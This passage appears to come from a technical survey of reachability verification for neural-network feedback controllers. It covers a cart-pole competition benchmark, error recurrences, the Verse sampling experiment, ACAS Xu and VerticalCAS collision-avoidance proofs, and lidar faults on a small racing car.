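x₁' = x₂,  x₂' = 2u,  x₃' = x₄,  x₄' = 30.6 sin x₃ − 6.25u cos x₃ − 0.2x₄

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ±0.1 | ±0.05 | ±0.1 | ±0.05 |
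| At every instant from 8 to 10 s | ±0.001 | no limit | ±0.001 | ±0.001 |

The enclosure therefore has to shrink to a hundredth of its initial width in position and angle. Without control, a small tilt would double about every 0.13 seconds.

Sasaki and colleagues call the 0.02 seconds the controller's "latency". They seem to mean the control period, because they comment on the benchmark's frequent control steps, but the word could also mean a delay between reading and acting.

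The benchmark first appeared in 2024, in the edition that Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, describe.

| Edition | Tool | Starting set | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GoTube | full | verified with 90% confidence | 39.9 s |
| 2024 | CORA | reduced | verified | 26.1 s |
| 2024 | CROWN-Reach | full, as far as reported | unknown | 6.2 s |
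| 2025 | CORA | all radii cut to 40% | verified | 241 s |
| 2026 | CORA | all radii cut to 40% | verified | 227 s |
| 2026 | CROWN-Reach | full, as far as reported | unknown | 6.5 s |

The row called "Balancing" in CROWN-Reach's 2026 results is almost certainly CartPole. The results have no row called CartPole, and none of the 12 benchmarks is called "Balancing". The row is also where CartPole was in 2024, with the same verdict and nearly the same time. JuliaReach and immrax list no result for CartPole.

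GoTube is statistical, so its result allows for a 10% chance of error and is not a proof. The result does suggest that the controller works from the full starting set and that the other tools fail because their enclosures are too loose.

CORA's proof covers only 2.6 percent (0.4⁴) of the starting set's volume. The proof took about 0.45 seconds per evaluation of the network, the same as CORA's proof for TORA's ReLU network. It therefore took long because of the number of samples, not because each step was unusually hard.

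### A recurrence for the width

The organisers suggest that frequent control steps may make the enclosures more conservative. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues offered this explanation in 2024 and Sasaki and colleagues repeated it in 2026, but neither group tested it in its report.

We can examine it with a simple model. Let w(k) be the half-width of the enclosure in one direction at sample k. Each control period multiplies this width by a factor a and adds a new error e:

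w(k+1) = a·w(k) + e

The solution is

w(k) = aᵏ·w(0) + e(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a)  if a ≠ 1
w(k) = w(0) + k·e  if a = 1

The table uses w(0) = 0.1 and e = 0.00001.

| a | After 50 samples | After 400 samples | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.037 | 0.0005 | stays near 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.1005 | 0.104 | grows by 0.00001 per sample |
| 1.02 | 0.27 | 277 | grows by 2% per sample |

If a is below 1, old errors fade and the width settles at e/(1 − a), so a run of 5,000 samples ends no wider than one of 500. If a equals 1, the errors add up. If a is above 1, the width grows exponentially, and almost all of the 277 here comes from the initial width rather than the new errors.

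Taking many samples is therefore not harmful in itself. For the cart-pole, the factor a must average below about 0.9885 to reduce 0.1 to 0.001 in the 400 samples before the tolerance applies. If a = 0.98, the error added at each sample must be at most 0.00002.

In a nonlinear loop, part of the new error grows with the square of the width. Suppose

w(k+1) = 0.98w(k) + 0.25w(k)²

This width shrinks only if it starts below 0.08. Starting at 0.1, it exceeds 1 after about 80 samples; starting at 0.04, it falls below 0.001 after about 220. The coefficient 0.25 is invented, but a threshold of this kind would explain why CORA succeeds when each radius is reduced to 40 percent but not with the full set.

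If so, dividing the starting set should help. Splitting each axis into three would give 81 pieces, each slightly smaller than the set CORA has already handled. At 227 seconds each, running them one after another would take about five hours. CORA's developers do not report trying this, and pieces away from the centre could behave differently.

### Errors that shrink with the period and errors that do not

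Sampling more often changes both a and e. To see how, we can reduce the cart-pole to the one direction in which the uncontrolled pole falls, where deviations grow at a rate of about 5.43 per second:

z' = 5.43z + u,  u = −10.86·z(kh)

One period multiplies z by a = 2 − e^(5.43h). For h = 0.02 this is 0.89.

Suppose the tool's bound on the network's output is loose by ±0.002. This error acts on the plant only while the input is held. It changes z by 0.00004 over a 0.02-second hold and by 0.000008 over a 0.004-second hold. Sampling five times as often produces five times as many errors, each about a fifth as large.

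Other errors arise at every sample, however short the period. For example, JuliaReach converts a Taylor model to a zonotope, and the loss from this conversion depends on the shape of the set, not on the time since the last conversion. Order reduction can have a similar effect. If such steps add ±0.00005 per sample, the enclosure settles at the half-widths given in the table.

| Control period | Samples in 10 s | a | From output errors of ±0.002 | From fixed errors of ±0.00005 |
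|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 s | 2,500 | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.0023 |
| 0.02 s | 500 | 0.89 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 s | 100 | 0.28 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 s | 50 | −0.96 | 0.019 | 0.0013 |
| 0.21 s | 47 | −1.13 | grows | grows |

Down to the shortest period in the table, sampling the network more often does not increase the effect of the output errors. It does increase the effect of the fixed errors, because as the period shrinks, a approaches 1 and the controller has less time to reduce one error before the next is added. With a tolerance of 0.001, the proof would succeed at a period of 0.02 seconds and fail at 0.004 seconds.

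A fixed loss can also be proportional to the width. If a conversion makes every set 5 percent wider, the factor at 0.02 seconds rises from 0.89 to 0.93, and the enclosure still shrinks. At 0.004 seconds the factor rises from 0.98 to 1.03, and the enclosure grows without limit.

If we put a new box around a rotating set at every sample, the total growth approaches a limit as the sampling period shrinks, as it did for the rotating square in the unicycle section, so re-boxing is not a fixed loss of this kind.

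A tool that loses the link between state and input fails here at any of these sampling periods. If it combines every z with every u, as in the x' = u example, the width grows a thousandfold in about 0.4 seconds with a period of 0.004 seconds, and in about 0.6 seconds with a period of 0.1 seconds, so slower sampling would hardly help.

The organisers' explanation is therefore plausible for tools that add a fixed amount of error at each sample, but the benchmark is also difficult because the plant is unstable and the tolerance is very tight. An error of 0.008 in the network's output, held for a single period, changes the pole's rotation rate by 0.001, which is the entire tolerance. No published experiment separates these causes for the cart-pole.

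### The Verse experiment

One experiment does isolate the effect of how a tool handles the samples, though on an easier system without a neural network. Li, Braught and colleagues (2026), in *Verse*, describe a Python framework for verifying systems of several interacting agents, and test it on the plant

x' = v,  v' = −4(x_s − 1) − v

where x_s is the position at the last sample. The controller acts 100 times per second for one second. The position starts between 0 and 0.05 and the velocity at 0.

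Li and colleagues describe the same controller to the tool in two ways. In the first, a simulator updates the held input internally, so the analysis treats the whole one-second period as one continuous flow. In the second, a clock triggers a discrete transition at every sample. At each transition, the tool computes the reachable set, encloses it in a box and starts again from that box.

They also run both versions with a quantised controller, which rounds its output to steps of 0.05. The size ratio in the table is the sum of the final set's widths in position and velocity, divided by the same sum for the starting set.

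| Controller | How the tool treats samples | Transitions | Time | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continuous output | inside the flow | 0 | 0.65 s | 1.21 |
| continuous output | one transition each | 124 | 10.33 s | 105.02 |
| quantised output | inside the flow | 0 | 0.62 s | 3.46 |
| quantised output | one transition each | 124 | 10.00 s | 127.55 |

The transitions make the run 16 times slower with either continuous or quantised output. They make the final set 87 times larger with continuous output and 37 times larger with quantised output.

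The gap narrows because quantisation loosens the first method's discrepancy bound. This bound limits how far apart two trajectories can be at a later time, given how far apart they start. Verse's engine fits the bound to simulations, then widens a simulated trajectory by that amount. If the control law is continuous, trajectories that start close together receive similar inputs. With quantisation, two nearly identical positions can lie on opposite sides of a rounding threshold and receive inputs that differ by a step of 0.05. The bound has to allow for this at every sample, even if the trajectories never separate, and the ratio rises from 1.21 to 3.46.

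The plant is linear apart from the quantisation, so we can check the continuous case by hand. The exact ratio at one second is about 1.26, slightly more than the 1.21 in the table. Either the reported set is for a slightly different time or the fitted bound misses a few states, which would matter in a safety proof.

Drawing the smallest possible box around the reachable states at each of 100 samples would give a ratio of only about 7, so boxes alone cannot explain the ratio of 105. Most of the remaining growth presumably comes from other losses at each transition, such as the loss from fitting a new discrepancy bound.

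The count of 124 transitions is also odd, because a 100 Hz controller takes only about 100 samples in a second. Sampling every 0.008 seconds, or every four of the analysis's 0.002-second time steps, would fit that count. If that is the cause, the two versions describe slightly different controllers, but the difference is far too small to explain a factor of 87.

The comparison supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, because the controller acts about equally often in both versions, but the set grows out of control only in the version that rebuilds it at every sample. The factor of 87 should not carry over to CORA, whose polynomial zonotopes preserve links that Verse's boxes drop. On a gearbox benchmark with frequent impacts, Verse's final set was 1,915 times as large as its starting set, compared with 18 times for CORA and 2 times for JuliaReach.

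A tool that needs a strict proof cannot hide the neural controller inside a simulator, but it can perform the lossy steps less often. In the recurrence with a = 0.98, a fixed error r at every sample leads to a half-width of 50r. If the tool simplifies the set only at every tenth sample, and each simplification still adds an error of r, the half-width just after a simplification is 5.5r. However, the tool must carry a more complicated set through the nine samples in between.

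### Choosing the control period

An engineer could also make the controller act less often. This reduces the number of fixed errors, but the plant runs longer between corrections. In the one-direction model, the fixed errors have little effect at a period of 0.1 seconds, but at 0.2 seconds the controller overcorrects so much that the loop is nearly unstable. At 0.21 seconds the loop is unstable, so no enclosure method could prove that it settles. The best period for the proof is an intermediate one that depends on the plant, the controller and the tool.

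Errors in the plant model also have longer to grow when the network is sampled less often. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (Schutz, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) approximates x' = sin x + u by x' = x + u for x between −1 and 1. The predicted and true states differ by at most (eᵗ − 1)/6 after t seconds without a new measurement. This bound is 0.018 after 0.1 seconds, 0.11 after 0.5 seconds and 0.29 after one second. Each measurement resets the prediction to the true state, so frequent sampling keeps the error small.

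A longer sampling period can nevertheless look safer if the analysis checks the constraints only at the samples. Schutz and colleagues show this for a cart with p' = v and v' = u, where position, velocity and input must stay between −10 and 10. They compute the set of states from which some controller can satisfy these limits at every future sample. This set is larger with a period of 1.5 seconds than with one of 0.5 seconds, even though the controller can react less often.

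For example, suppose the cart starts at p = 9 with v = 8 and brakes with u = −10, the hardest braking permitted. After 1.5 seconds it is at p = 9.75, within the limit, and moving back at a speed of 7. An input of 4.67 for the next 1.5 seconds brings it to rest at p = 4.5. Every sample satisfies the constraints, but the cart exceeded the limit between samples, reaching p = 12.2 after 0.8 seconds. A check at 0.5 seconds would already have found it at p = 11.75.

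To compare periods fairly, Schutz and colleagues keep a short time step for checking the constraints and let the input change only at every M-th step. They prove that the set of controllable states never grows as M increases. They add a bound on the model's error to cover the instants between the short steps. A controller could use these sets to vary its period. It can switch to a shorter period at any measurement where the state is in the set for the longer one, but it has to steer the state back into that smaller set before it slows down again.

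These sets concern the best possible controller for each period. A trained network is one fixed controller, and acting more often does not always improve its behaviour, as with the single pendulum. Changing the cart-pole's control period to make the proof easier would therefore mean verifying the new loop from the beginning, and probably retraining the network first.

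## Aircraft collision avoidance: networks that choose from a list of commands

In the systems described so far, a small change in the sampled state produced only a small change in the control input. In aircraft collision avoidance systems, a network scores a short list of advisories once a second, such as "climb" or "turn left", and the system issues the one with the best score. Two nearly identical states can therefore receive opposite commands.

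The networks replace large tables. The designers of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems, computed a score for every advisory in millions of encounter situations. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the tables for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, take up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics. Networks that approximate them need about 3 megabytes. Julian and Kochenderfer built a similar system for research in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Its networks choose the same advisory as the table 94.9 percent of the time, so a safety argument about the table doesn't carry over to the networks.

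### A jump in the control input

Each advisory stands for a fixed command, so the input is constant within a region of states and jumps at the region's border. If a tool can show that the network chooses the same advisory for every state in the current set, it has the exact input. It then doesn't need to bound the error from approximating the network or track how the input depends on the state. If a border runs through the set, the tool has to compute the reachable set under several commands.

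A simple example is the plant x' = u with a control period of 0.5 seconds. The controller gives u = −1 if x is at least 0 and u = +1 otherwise. The state starts between −0.1 and 0.3.

| Treatment | States after one period |
|---|---|
| Cut the set at the border | [−0.5, −0.2] and [0.4, 0.5] |
| Apply both commands to the whole set | [−0.6, −0.2] and [0.4, 0.8] |
| Put one interval around both branches | [−0.6, 0.8] |

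The single interval contains 0, although no trajectory is there. In aircraft collision avoidance, the proof fails if one branch passes above the other aircraft and a second branch passes below it, because any convex set containing both branches also contains collision states.

A tool can find the possible commands by bounding each score separately. Suppose the lowest score wins and the bounds for three advisories are [1, 3], [2, 5] and [4, 6]. The third advisory cannot win, because its score is at least 4 and the first one's is at most 3. The tool must keep the second as a possibility, because separate intervals don't show whether its score is always higher than the first one's. Loose network bounds therefore produce extra branches here, whereas in the earlier systems they produced a wider set of inputs.

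### ACAS Xu, followed forwards

Clavière and colleagues analyse an encounter between two aircraft at the same altitude. The ownship, which carries ACAS Xu, flies at 700 feet per second. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at 600 feet per second and first appears 8,000 feet away. The ownship can fly straight or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A distance below 500 feet counts as a collision.

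ACAS Xu has 45 networks, and which one runs depends on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. When the aircraft are at equal altitude, only five are needed, one for each previous advisory. The analysis therefore works with pairs, each made up of a box of aircraft states and the current command. It also allows the network a full second to compute, so a command based on one sample takes effect at the next.

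1. **Enclose the motion.** The solver DynIBEX encloses one second of flight under the current command in ten integration steps, including the times between samples.
2. **Prepare the network's input.** Interval arithmetic converts the box at the start of the second into distances and angles.
3. **Bound the scores.** The current command selects the network, and the tool ReluVal computes an interval for each of its five scores. Running a program on sets instead of single values in this way is called abstract interpretation.
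4. **Branch.** Every command that could have the lowest score forms a new pair with the box at the end of the second.

Each new pair keeps the whole box, as in the second row of the table above. One pair can produce five, so 20 seconds could produce up to 5²⁰ pairs, about 95 trillion. Clavière and colleagues prevent this by merging boxes, but only those with the same command. While there are more than five pairs, the tool takes the two such boxes whose centres are closest and replaces them with the smallest box that contains both.

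Merging makes the boxes wider. Suppose the aircraft turns left for a second at 1.5 degrees per second in one branch, turns right at the same rate in another, and then flies straight in both. The two headings differ by 3 degrees, or 0.05 radians, so the merged box is at least that wide in heading. The distance rule, as published, adds squared feet to squared radians, so heading has almost no effect on which boxes are merged. But a heading error of 0.05 radians shifts an aircraft flying at 600 feet per second by 30 feet every second.

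The starting set has to be divided before the analysis, because a box around the whole 8,000-foot circle would contain its centre, where the aircraft collide. Clavière and colleagues cut the circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's possible headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, which gives 198,764 pieces. If the proof fails for a piece, the tool halves it in both position coordinates and in heading, up to twice.

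After about 12 days on 24 processor cores, the tool had proved safety for 90.3 percent of the starting states. The share was about 75 percent for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, compared with 85 to 100 percent from other directions. The tool could not determine whether the other 9.7 percent of starting states are safe. Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller when an encounter begins in one of these states.

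The time limit may explain part of the gap. A piece counts as proved only if the intruder has certainly left the circle within 20 seconds. For example, an intruder might appear 45 degrees to the right, on a heading 60 degrees to the left of the ownship's. If neither aircraft turns, the intruder passes safely, about 1,000 feet away, but takes 24 seconds to cross the circle. The tool cannot count such an encounter as proved unless a turn shortens it.

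### Fixed cells and slow pilots

Another way to limit branching is to divide the state space into fixed cells. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) does this for VerticalCAS, a research system that tells pilots to climb or descend. For each cell, a network verifier determines which advisories can occur somewhere in it. The method then assumes that any of them can occur anywhere in the cell, computes where the aircraft could be a second later, and marks every cell that this region touches. Branches that enter the same cell merge.

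The network has to be analysed only once per cell, before the reachability analysis starts. Analysing 3.65 million cells with the verifier Reluplex took 175 processor-hours. Their second paper used a different grid, slightly larger networks and the verifier ReluVal, which completed 52.5 million queries in 5.5 hours.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. Analysing HorizontalCAS, a research system modelled on ACAS Xu, took 74.1 million cells and 227 processor-hours, even with both aircraft's speeds fixed. The method also rounds the reachable set outwards to whole cells every second. It computes reachable states only at the sample instants, so Clavière and colleagues call it not totally sound.

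In return, the method can cover unlimited time. There are finitely many cells, and in these experiments the set of reachable cells eventually stopped changing. For VerticalCAS, this happened 29 seconds after the aircraft lost horizontal separation, so the set at that point also covers all later times.

Pilots do not follow advisories exactly, so Julian and Kochenderfer let the ownship's acceleration differ from its nominal value by up to δ. The aircraft must be at least 100 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation.

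| δ (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation (ft) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | yes |
| 3 | 200 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | no |

The proof at δ = 5 holds with a margin of one foot. The result at δ = 6 is again "unknown", not a proven collision.

To model a slow pilot, Julian and Kochenderfer allow the pilot to follow any advisory from the last few seconds. The analysis then has to track the recent advisories for each cell. With nine advisories and a three-second history, there are up to 729 possible sequences.

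With a delay of three seconds, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the ownship is slightly below the intruder and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following earlier advice to climb. The ownship ends up above the intruder, so the system reverses its advice and tells the pilot to climb. By then the pilot has begun the descent. This cycle can repeat until the aircraft collide. Safety can be proved again if the system is not allowed to reverse its advice more than once.

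Sensor errors cause a similar problem for HorizontalCAS. When the position could be wrong by 5 percent of the distance, bounding the networks took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. Many cells then allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals.

### Backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) work backwards from collisions, because an encounter can begin in a vast number of ways but a collision happens within a circle of only 500 feet.

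They first change the controller slightly by rounding the state to a grid before the network reads it. The coarsest grid has steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Because the network can then receive only finitely many different inputs, they can simply run it on each one, without bounding its output. At a constant turn rate, the aircraft's positions and velocity components also follow a linear equation, so a single matrix takes a set of states back by exactly one second. The sets are star sets, which NNV also uses. The search repeats these steps:

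1. Take a set of states and the command that led to it, beginning with a piece of the collision region.
2. Compute where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. For each of the five advisories that could have been in force before, run the corresponding network on every rounded state in that earlier set. Keep the states for which it issues the required command.
4. If a kept state lies beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, a complete path to a collision exists. If no states remain, the piece is safe. Otherwise go back another second.

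The search also branches, because each step has five possible earlier advisories and may split the set along the rounding grid. But a branch ends as soon as no network would have issued the command it requires.

Bak and Tran divided the collision region into about 1.27 million pieces. They usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute, whatever order they searched the pieces in. They then ran the original networks, without rounding, from the same starting states, and the aircraft collided again. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that never turns and an ownship that obeys immediately, all of which favour the system.

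In one of these encounters, the system causes the collision. An intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind an ownship flying at 114. We calculate from the published starting state that the aircraft would pass about 4,300 feet apart if both flew straight. Instead, the system turns the ownship back into the intruder's path, and after about a minute they are 254 feet apart. In another, 159-second case, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder wraps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input causes the collision.

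Random simulation finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. Across 150 million simulations, the fastest ownship in a collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882 feet per second.

With a finer grid, the search found no path to a collision for ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The result rules out collisions only for the rounded controller, and only at whole seconds. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision circle in 0.42 seconds, so the search could miss a collision that happens between two checks. This limit doesn't affect the collisions Bak and Tran found, because those occur at whole seconds.

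Bak and Tran also ran their method with the two fixed speeds used for HorizontalCAS. They proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds, or at most about 2.2 processor-hours, compared with 227 processor-hours for the cell-based method. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, however, covers networks that receive unrounded states.

### VerticalCAS in the competition

The competition's version of VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, so the advisory serves as the controller's memory. Each network reads the intruder's relative altitude h, the ownship's climb rate v and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Sasaki and colleagues define the motion by a discrete-time map with steps of one second, where a is the acceleration the pilot chooses:

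h(k+1) = h(k) − v(k) − a(k)/2
v(k+1) = v(k) + a(k)

The term a/2, which forward Euler would leave out, makes the map's altitude exact after each second of constant acceleration. The map doesn't describe the altitudes in between.

Some advisories let the pilot choose among three accelerations. After "clear of conflict", the acceleration can be −g/8, 0 or g/8. After "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", it can be g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, unless the advisory is repeated and the pilot already complies. Strengthened climb advisories allow only g/3. The values for descending are the same with the opposite sign.

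The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it at one of four rates. After each of the first ten seconds, the altitudes must differ by more than 100 feet, whatever accelerations the pilot chooses. The tools do not check every choice, because they fix in advance whether the pilot always takes the middle acceleration or always takes the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closer together.

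CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases. JuliaReach ran only the four cases with the middle rule, and it agrees with them on those. The numbers in brackets are the smallest separations, in feet, that we get from the map if the intruder starts 129 feet below and the network immediately advises against descending.

| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration | Strongest permitted climb |
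|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified (108.8) | verified (106.1) | (111.5) |
| 22.5 | verified (102.8) | falsified (97.7) | (105.5) |
| 25.5 | falsified (94.8) | falsified (88.7) | (99.5) |
| 28.5 | falsified (85.8) | falsified (79.4) | (91.8) |

This calculation matches all eight verdicts. It also shows that no network could meet the requirement for the two fastest descents, because even the strongest permitted climb, begun in the first second, leaves less than 100 feet of vertical separation. The four "falsified" verdicts for those descents are therefore due to the starting states, not the networks.

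At all ten checks, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so a falsified verdict here does not mean a collision. The verdicts are therefore compatible with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, which requires vertical separation only once horizontal separation is lost.

A verified result applies only to a pilot who follows the chosen rule at every step, not to one who accelerates gently in one second and hard in the next, reacts late, or uses a value between the listed ones. Verifying the worst rule doesn't prove safety for these other pilots. A different altitude can change the next advisory, so the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest in the next second may not be the most dangerous over ten seconds. However, a violation under either rule disproves the full specification, because the pilot is allowed to act that way. The full specification is therefore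 false for three of the four descent rates and still undecided for 19.5 feet per second.

Three choices in each of ten seconds give at most 59,049 sequences. CORA took 0.12 seconds for the worst rule at 19.5 feet per second. If each sequence took that long, CORA could try them all in about two hours. Some sequences might need more computation if the state set reaches a border between advisories.

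### Whether branches or width limit the horizon

In the competition's version, any difficulty would come from the pilot's choices, not from the width of the set. Each run starts with a single climb rate, so the altitude range stays exactly 4 feet wide as long as all states receive the same advisory and acceleration. CROWN-Reach checks at every step that only one advisory is possible.

A wider set generally touches more borders and so produces more branches. If the set's width is a tenth of the distance between borders, it touches 1.1 advisory regions per step on average. If each branch keeps that full width, the number of branches grows as follows.

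| Steps | Constant width | Width grows by 5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 21 |
| 60 | 300 | 100 billion |

The quantised controller in the Verse experiment also had jumps of this kind, but the tool covered them with one wider set. Merging likewise reduces the number of branches but widens the boxes. In Clavière and colleagues' analysis, the limit of five pairs stops the number of branches from growing rapidly, so only the width of the boxes limits the horizon. The analysis uses 198,764 starting pieces largely to keep the boxes narrow, and they account for much of the 12 days. Bak and Tran's backward steps are exact for the rounded system, so they add no spurious width to the sets, and they could follow paths for up to 159 seconds. Their computing time depends on how many branches survive.

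Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, prove safety without following sets through time. They start with a rule that lists the permitted commands in each state and has already been proved safe for unlimited time. A network verifier then checks that the network always chooses a permitted command in every state the system can reach under the rule. Each check covers a single decision, so branches and set width cannot accumulate from one decision to the next. For VerticalCAS, the method proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and found all the regions with counterexamples in others. It requires a suitable rule, and a network that breaks the rule may still be safe.

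## Small vehicles on real hardware: late samples, sensor faults and verification during operation

When ten neural networks with safety proofs steered a model racing car through an ordinary corridor, the car crashed in 36 of 100 runs. The proofs assumed that each network received correct sensor readings exactly ten times per second and that its output took effect immediately. On real hardware, sensors fail, samples arrive early or late, and computing an output takes time.

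### A racing car that steers by lidar

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, trained networks to steer an F1/10 car, which is a tenth the size of a real racing car, through corridors with right-angled turns. The network reads a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser rays, and sets the steering angle δ between −15 and 15 degrees. With the throttle held constant, the model of the car is

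x' = v cos θ,  y' = v sin θ,  v' = 1.633(2.4 − v),  θ' = v tan δ / 0.45

where v is the speed in metres per second and θ is the heading.

The network receives lidar distances instead of the state, so the analysis also needs a model of the lidar. If a wall is at a perpendicular distance D and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the ray has length D / cos φ. Near a corner, the rays can reach up to four walls, and the car's position and heading determine which wall each ray meets.

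This formula is hard to bound for rays that run almost parallel to a wall. If the wall is one metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the length of a ray at φ = 10° by about 3 millimetres, but changes the length of a ray at φ = 75° by 27 centimetres. If a ray could hit either of two walls, the analysis also has to handle each case separately.

The car starts within a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of the corridor. It must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, or 70 control periods. Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, which turns the network into differential equations, because they could not encode the lidar model in other tools. They divided the starting range into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide.

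| Rays read by the network | Controllers tried | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 10 |
| 41 | 2 | 1, except for 2 of its 100 pieces |
| 61 | 2 | 0 |

A full scan has 1,081 rays. We calculate from the average time per piece that each successful 21-ray proof took between 53 and 466 processor-hours. The network accounted for only 8 to 20 percent of this time, and the car and lidar models accounted for the rest.

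### What the physical car did

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car for ten seven-second runs with each 21-ray controller, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model. They did this once with most reflective surfaces covered and once with the corridor unmodified. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| | Reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified corridor |
|---|---|---|
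| Ten verified controllers | 90 of 100 safe | 64 of 100 safe |
| Two controllers without a proof | 19 of 20 safe | 8 of 20 safe |

When a surface reflects a ray away, the lidar registers no obstacle in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to such faults, including the crashes in the covered corridor, where some faults remained. The model fitted the other rays fairly well, with more than 90 percent of them within 5 centimetres of the prediction when the car was standing still.

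The paper concludes from the runs in the covered corridor that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour. But the two controllers without a proof did just as well there, so the runs are better evidence for the lidar model than for verification as a way to tell good controllers from bad ones.

The size of the pieces needed for a proof may still indicate how robust a controller is. In the unmodified corridor, the controllers that Verisig could verify in 0.5-centimetre pieces were safe in 52 of 70 runs, while those that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces were safe in 12 of 30. However, all six controllers trained with one of the two algorithms were in the first group, so the training algorithm could explain the difference. One controller verified with the larger pieces was safe in only 2 of 10 runs.

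The faults can be reproduced in simulation. With five rays missing around the corner, four of the controllers were safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 percent of simulated runs. On the real car, the same four were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of 10 runs. Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network that withstood these faults.

### Sensor error as an input to the network

An analysis can include sensor errors by giving the network x + e, where x is the true state and e is the error, while the plant still evolves from x. The tool then bounds the network's output over a set of states widened by the largest possible error, but computes the plant's motion from the original set. Since the error can differ at every sample, each sample needs a new symbol for e.

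We can calculate the effect of measurement error using a simplified model of the racing car. At 2.4 m/s and small steering angles, the heading follows θ' ≈ 5.33δ. If the controller steers by δ = −1.5θ, the heading changes at a rate of −8 times its last measured value. With exact measurements, a fifth of the heading error remains after 0.1 seconds. With a measurement error e of up to ±0.02 radians, the next heading is 0.2θ − 0.8e, so the enclosure settles at ±0.02 radians instead of shrinking to zero.

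A small error bound like this cannot cover a reflected ray, whose reading can jump by metres. Letting every suspect ray take any value from its true length to the maximum would cover such jumps, but would also include many readings that never occur. Analysing each fault pattern separately avoids these extra readings, but there are 20,349 ways to lose five of 21 rays at a single sample.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents a method that works backwards from collisions on a grid of states. At each grid point, a network verifier bounds the commands the network could give for any permitted error. The method then solves an equation for the states from which the worst of these commands can lead to a collision. In a test with a simulated rover, NNV's sets of unsafe starting states had 1.9 to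 3.2 times the volume of this method's sets, and the ratio grew with the time horizon. However, the method assumes continuous feedback, and its grid becomes impractical with many state variables.

The results in the same paper depend heavily on the error bound. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, Lin and colleagues took their bounds from a network's errors on test images. They could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for bounds that cover up to 99.68 percent of those errors, but the proof does not apply if an error exceeds the bound. For the rover, whose position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in the dark, they calculated how long it can drive safely before it has to switch on its headlights.

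### Samples that come early or late

Most published methods assume perfect timing. Kochdumper and colleagues, for example, update the input at exactly regular intervals. Harapanahalli and colleagues allow any increasing sequence of update times, but do not account for update times that are unknown in advance.

Suppose the next sample can come at any time between h − j and h + j after the last one. A tool can cover this variation, called jitter, as follows.

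1. Compute the flowpipe under the held input up to time h + j.
2. Take the union of its sets from h − j to h + j. It contains the state at the next sample, whenever that comes.
3. Bound the network over this union and start the next period from it.

The union is wider than the set at a single instant by up to the speed times 2j. In the steering example, suppose the heading starts between −0.1 and 0.1 radians and j is 0.01 seconds. The heading changes by at most 0.8 radians per second, so jitter adds up to 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 radians. The next set is 0.056 radians wide instead of 0.04. The enclosure still shrinks each period, but to 28 percent of its width instead of 20 percent.

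How much timing errors affect the car's position depends on whether they accumulate. If the controller times each sample from the previous one, the 70th sample can come anywhere between 6.3 and 7.7 seconds. At 2.4 m/s, the car's position at that sample is uncertain by about 3.4 metres along the corridor. If a steady clock triggers the samples, each at most 0.01 seconds early or late, the uncertainty stays below 5 centimetres. To compute this smaller uncertainty, a tool has to track the clock time as an extra variable. Otherwise it adds the timing error again in every period.

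### Outputs that arrive late

If the network needs d seconds to compute its output, the previous command continues to act during that time. The state x at the sample therefore no longer determines what happens next, and the tool has to keep the old command as an extra state. For a delay of at most one period, each period has these steps:

1. Compute the network's new output from the state at the sample.
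2. Run the plant for d seconds with the old command.
3. Run it for the remaining h − d seconds with the new one.
4. Pass both the state and the new command on to the next period.

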